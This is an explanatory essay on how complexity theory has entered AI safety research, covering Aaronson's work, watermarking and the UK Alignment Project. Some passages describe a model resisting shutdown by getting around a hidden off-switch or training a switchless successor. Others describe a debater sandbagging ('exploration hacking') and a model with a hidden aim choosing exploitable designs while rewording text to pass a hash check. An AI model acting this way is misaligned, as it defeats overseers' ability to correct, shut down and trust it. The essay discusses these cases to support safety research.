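In his 2011 essay, Aaronson asked why complexity theory had influenced philosophy so much less than computability theory had. He suggested that computability might have richer implications or might have come first, that the mathematics might put outsiders off, and that recent results might need more time to spread. He also noted that Gödel, Turing, Wittgenstein and Russell had taken part in one intellectual conversation, which ended with the Second World War. He suspected that complexity theorists were partly to blame for not explaining what they could offer.

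Aaronson offered these as guesses about philosophy, and it is also a guess that they apply to AI safety. This is plausible because early writers on Friendly AI borrowed heavily from logic. They often mentioned Turing, Gödel and Löb in their debates but seldom discussed running time.

Aaronson's reasons for staying away from AI safety are better documented. In *OpenAI!*, his June 2022 announcement that he was joining the company, he wrote that he had known about the AI-risk community since around 2005 but had kept his distance. He had thought people knew so little about a future superintelligence that anything they did about it would probably be useless or counterproductive. He could also think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream science. He changed his mind because systems such as GPT-3 gave researchers something to test their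 ideas on, and because Christiano and others had begun to develop a mathematical theory.

By then most safety researchers were running experiments on trained models. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, an October 2025 talk, Aaronson described the field's recent progress as "almost entirely empirical". Researchers had learned a lot about training models on human feedback, provoking them to scheme and looking inside them, mostly by trying things out. This helps to explain why complexity theory stayed marginal in the 2020s, but not why it was marginal in 2012, when there were no such models to experiment on. The most likely explanation is that complexity theory was neglected at first because MIRI was interested in agents with unlimited computing power, and later because researchers focused on experiments, while the lack of a definition was an obstacle throughout.

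### Complexity theorists arrive

Aaronson gave Christiano, his former student, most of the credit for bringing ideas from complexity theory into AI safety through debate and iterated amplification. He found that the safety researchers he met were more enthusiastic than he was about using theorems like IP = PSPACE.

One project he considered was a theory of learning in environments where a single wrong query could be fatal. A commenter pointed out that approximating the best possible long-run performance is NP-hard if some mistakes are irreversible, because the learner has to plan around dangers it can't safely test. A learner that can recover from any mistake can come close to the best performance in polynomial time.

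Aaronson also wanted to know how far a weak system can verify a stronger one. If P ≠ NP, there are problems whose solutions are quick to check but can't always be found in polynomial time. The gap between checking and finding is much smaller in machine learning, where recognising a picture of a cat is only somewhat easier than producing one. He wondered whether interaction or debate could widen that gap.

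His best-known result from this period is a watermark for text. Suppose a model's next word is "shut" with probability 0.7 or "closed" with probability 0.3. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key and the preceding words to give each candidate a number r between 0 and 1, and the system picks the word with the largest r^(1/p), where p is that word's probability. The system still picks each word with its usual probability, so the text gets no worse. Anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and see that they are unusually high for the chosen words. The numbers look random to everyone else, under an assumption that can hold only if P ≠ NP.

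OpenAI never deployed the watermark, partly because it feared losing customers, but Google DeepMind uses a very similar one. A watermark helps teachers catch students who cheat, but it doesn't make the model safer.

In 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave Aaronson what he called a large grant to build his group in Austin over three years. One of his ideas is to give a model a hidden off-switch, a secret phrase that shuts it down and that the model can't find by examining its own weights. But a dangerous model could get around the switch without finding the phrase, by wrapping itself in code that overwrites anything resembling a shutdown command or by training a successor that has no switch. Nobody has yet defined what it would mean for such a switch to be impossible to remove without a loss large enough to deter the model.

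Aaronson is also working on a question from Neyman about how much the full record of a network's training would help in understanding the network. That record is far longer than the weights, and Neyman asks whether a digest no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights' length would always help as much.

Aaronson's possible counterexample uses the arithmetic behind RSA encryption. Let N be the product of two secret primes p and q, let a long number x represent the training record, and let bˣ modulo N represent the trained model. Anyone who knows x can quickly compute cˣ modulo N for any other number c. The remainder when x is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1) works just as well and is much shorter. For example, if N is 3 × 11 = 33 and x is 1,000,003, the remainder on division by 20 is 3, so 2ˣ and 2³ both give 8 modulo 33.

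But nobody knows how to compute this digest, or any other short one that works, without factoring N. If no such method exists, the developers of some systems would have to keep the whole record for an auditor. The function is artificial, though, and real networks may be easier to summarise.

### The UK programme

The largest public effort to recruit theorists began on 30 July 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute launched a fund of more than £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says the institute chose areas it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates", including computational complexity theory. For comparison, ARIA, another British agency, announced £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024.

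The institute's list of complexity-theory problems gives most space to debate. One open question is whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate, the role Bob played in the factoring example, needs an exponential-time algorithm. The institute suspects that it does and asks for a proof or a counterexample. Another is how to stop debaters from exploiting people's systematic mistakes. A third concerns "exploration hacking", in which a debater withholds its best answers so that training never reinforces them.

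The list also covers hidden backdoors, heuristic arguments and a problem it calls unexploitable search. Suppose the plant's owners ask a model to design a controller, and 1,000 designs would score equally well. A model with a hidden aim could always choose one that leaves an opening for a later attack. The owners could try to limit its choice by requiring the text of the design to have a particular hash, a short code computed from the text. But the model could keep its preferred design and reword the description until the hash matched, which would take about 1,000 attempts for a ten-bit hash. The institute asks for a restriction that applies to the design itself, not just its wording.

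In February 2026 the fund grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The fund averages about £450,000 per project, and individual grants range from £50,000 to £1 million.

The announcement gives no breakdown by field, so complexity theory's share is unclear. Of the three projects it describes as examples, only an AI system that separates proposing hypotheses from checking them resembles an interactive proof. The other two are a study of incentives by economists and a more predictable training method.

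The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist and a co-author of the original debate proposal, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving to start a non-profit for alignment research. He thinks AI companies pursue a fairly narrow range of safety strategies and independent groups should try others, although he doesn't think any single approach is likely to work.

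Papers in the area now also appear at established conferences. In 2025 the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted Hammond and Adam-Day's paper on neural interactive proofs and Adolfi and colleagues' paper on circuit discovery. In 2026 Nayebi's agreement bounds appeared at AAAI, a large general AI conference, and Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem appeared at FORC. A few papers a year at such conferences is a change from 2012, but still a tiny fraction of what the conferences publish.

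### Does the area deserve more attention?

When Aaronson announced his grant in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, one sceptical reader asked how anyone could build a theory of alignment before there was a good theory of deep learning. Another worried that theorists were choosing topics to make their field look important next to engineers' success, and asked why proofs would make AI safer than engineering does.

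Aaronson accepted that theory would probably play a smaller part than experiments. But he repeated an argument that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had made to him in 2022, that "we tried it and it worked" is no longer good enough when the concern is safety. He also pointed out that theoretical computer scientists had created the foundations of modern cryptography, so it was at least worth finding out whether they could help with AI safety.

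The comparison with cryptography is only partly encouraging. Cryptographers design ciphers so that they can prove things about them, whereas AI developers train networks that nobody designed in detail. Computational hardness also helps cryptographers by stopping attackers, but it mostly hinders the people who have to check AI networks.

Andrea Lincoln, a complexity theorist who advises the UK programme, gives a stronger reason for the work. The UK AI Security Institute quotes her view that provable guarantees are appropriate when a solution "must be robust to optimization pressure". A test that catches most faults can stop working once developers train a system to pass it or an attacker looks for what it misses. A proof that covers every input still holds in both cases, but it guarantees only the property that someone has specified.
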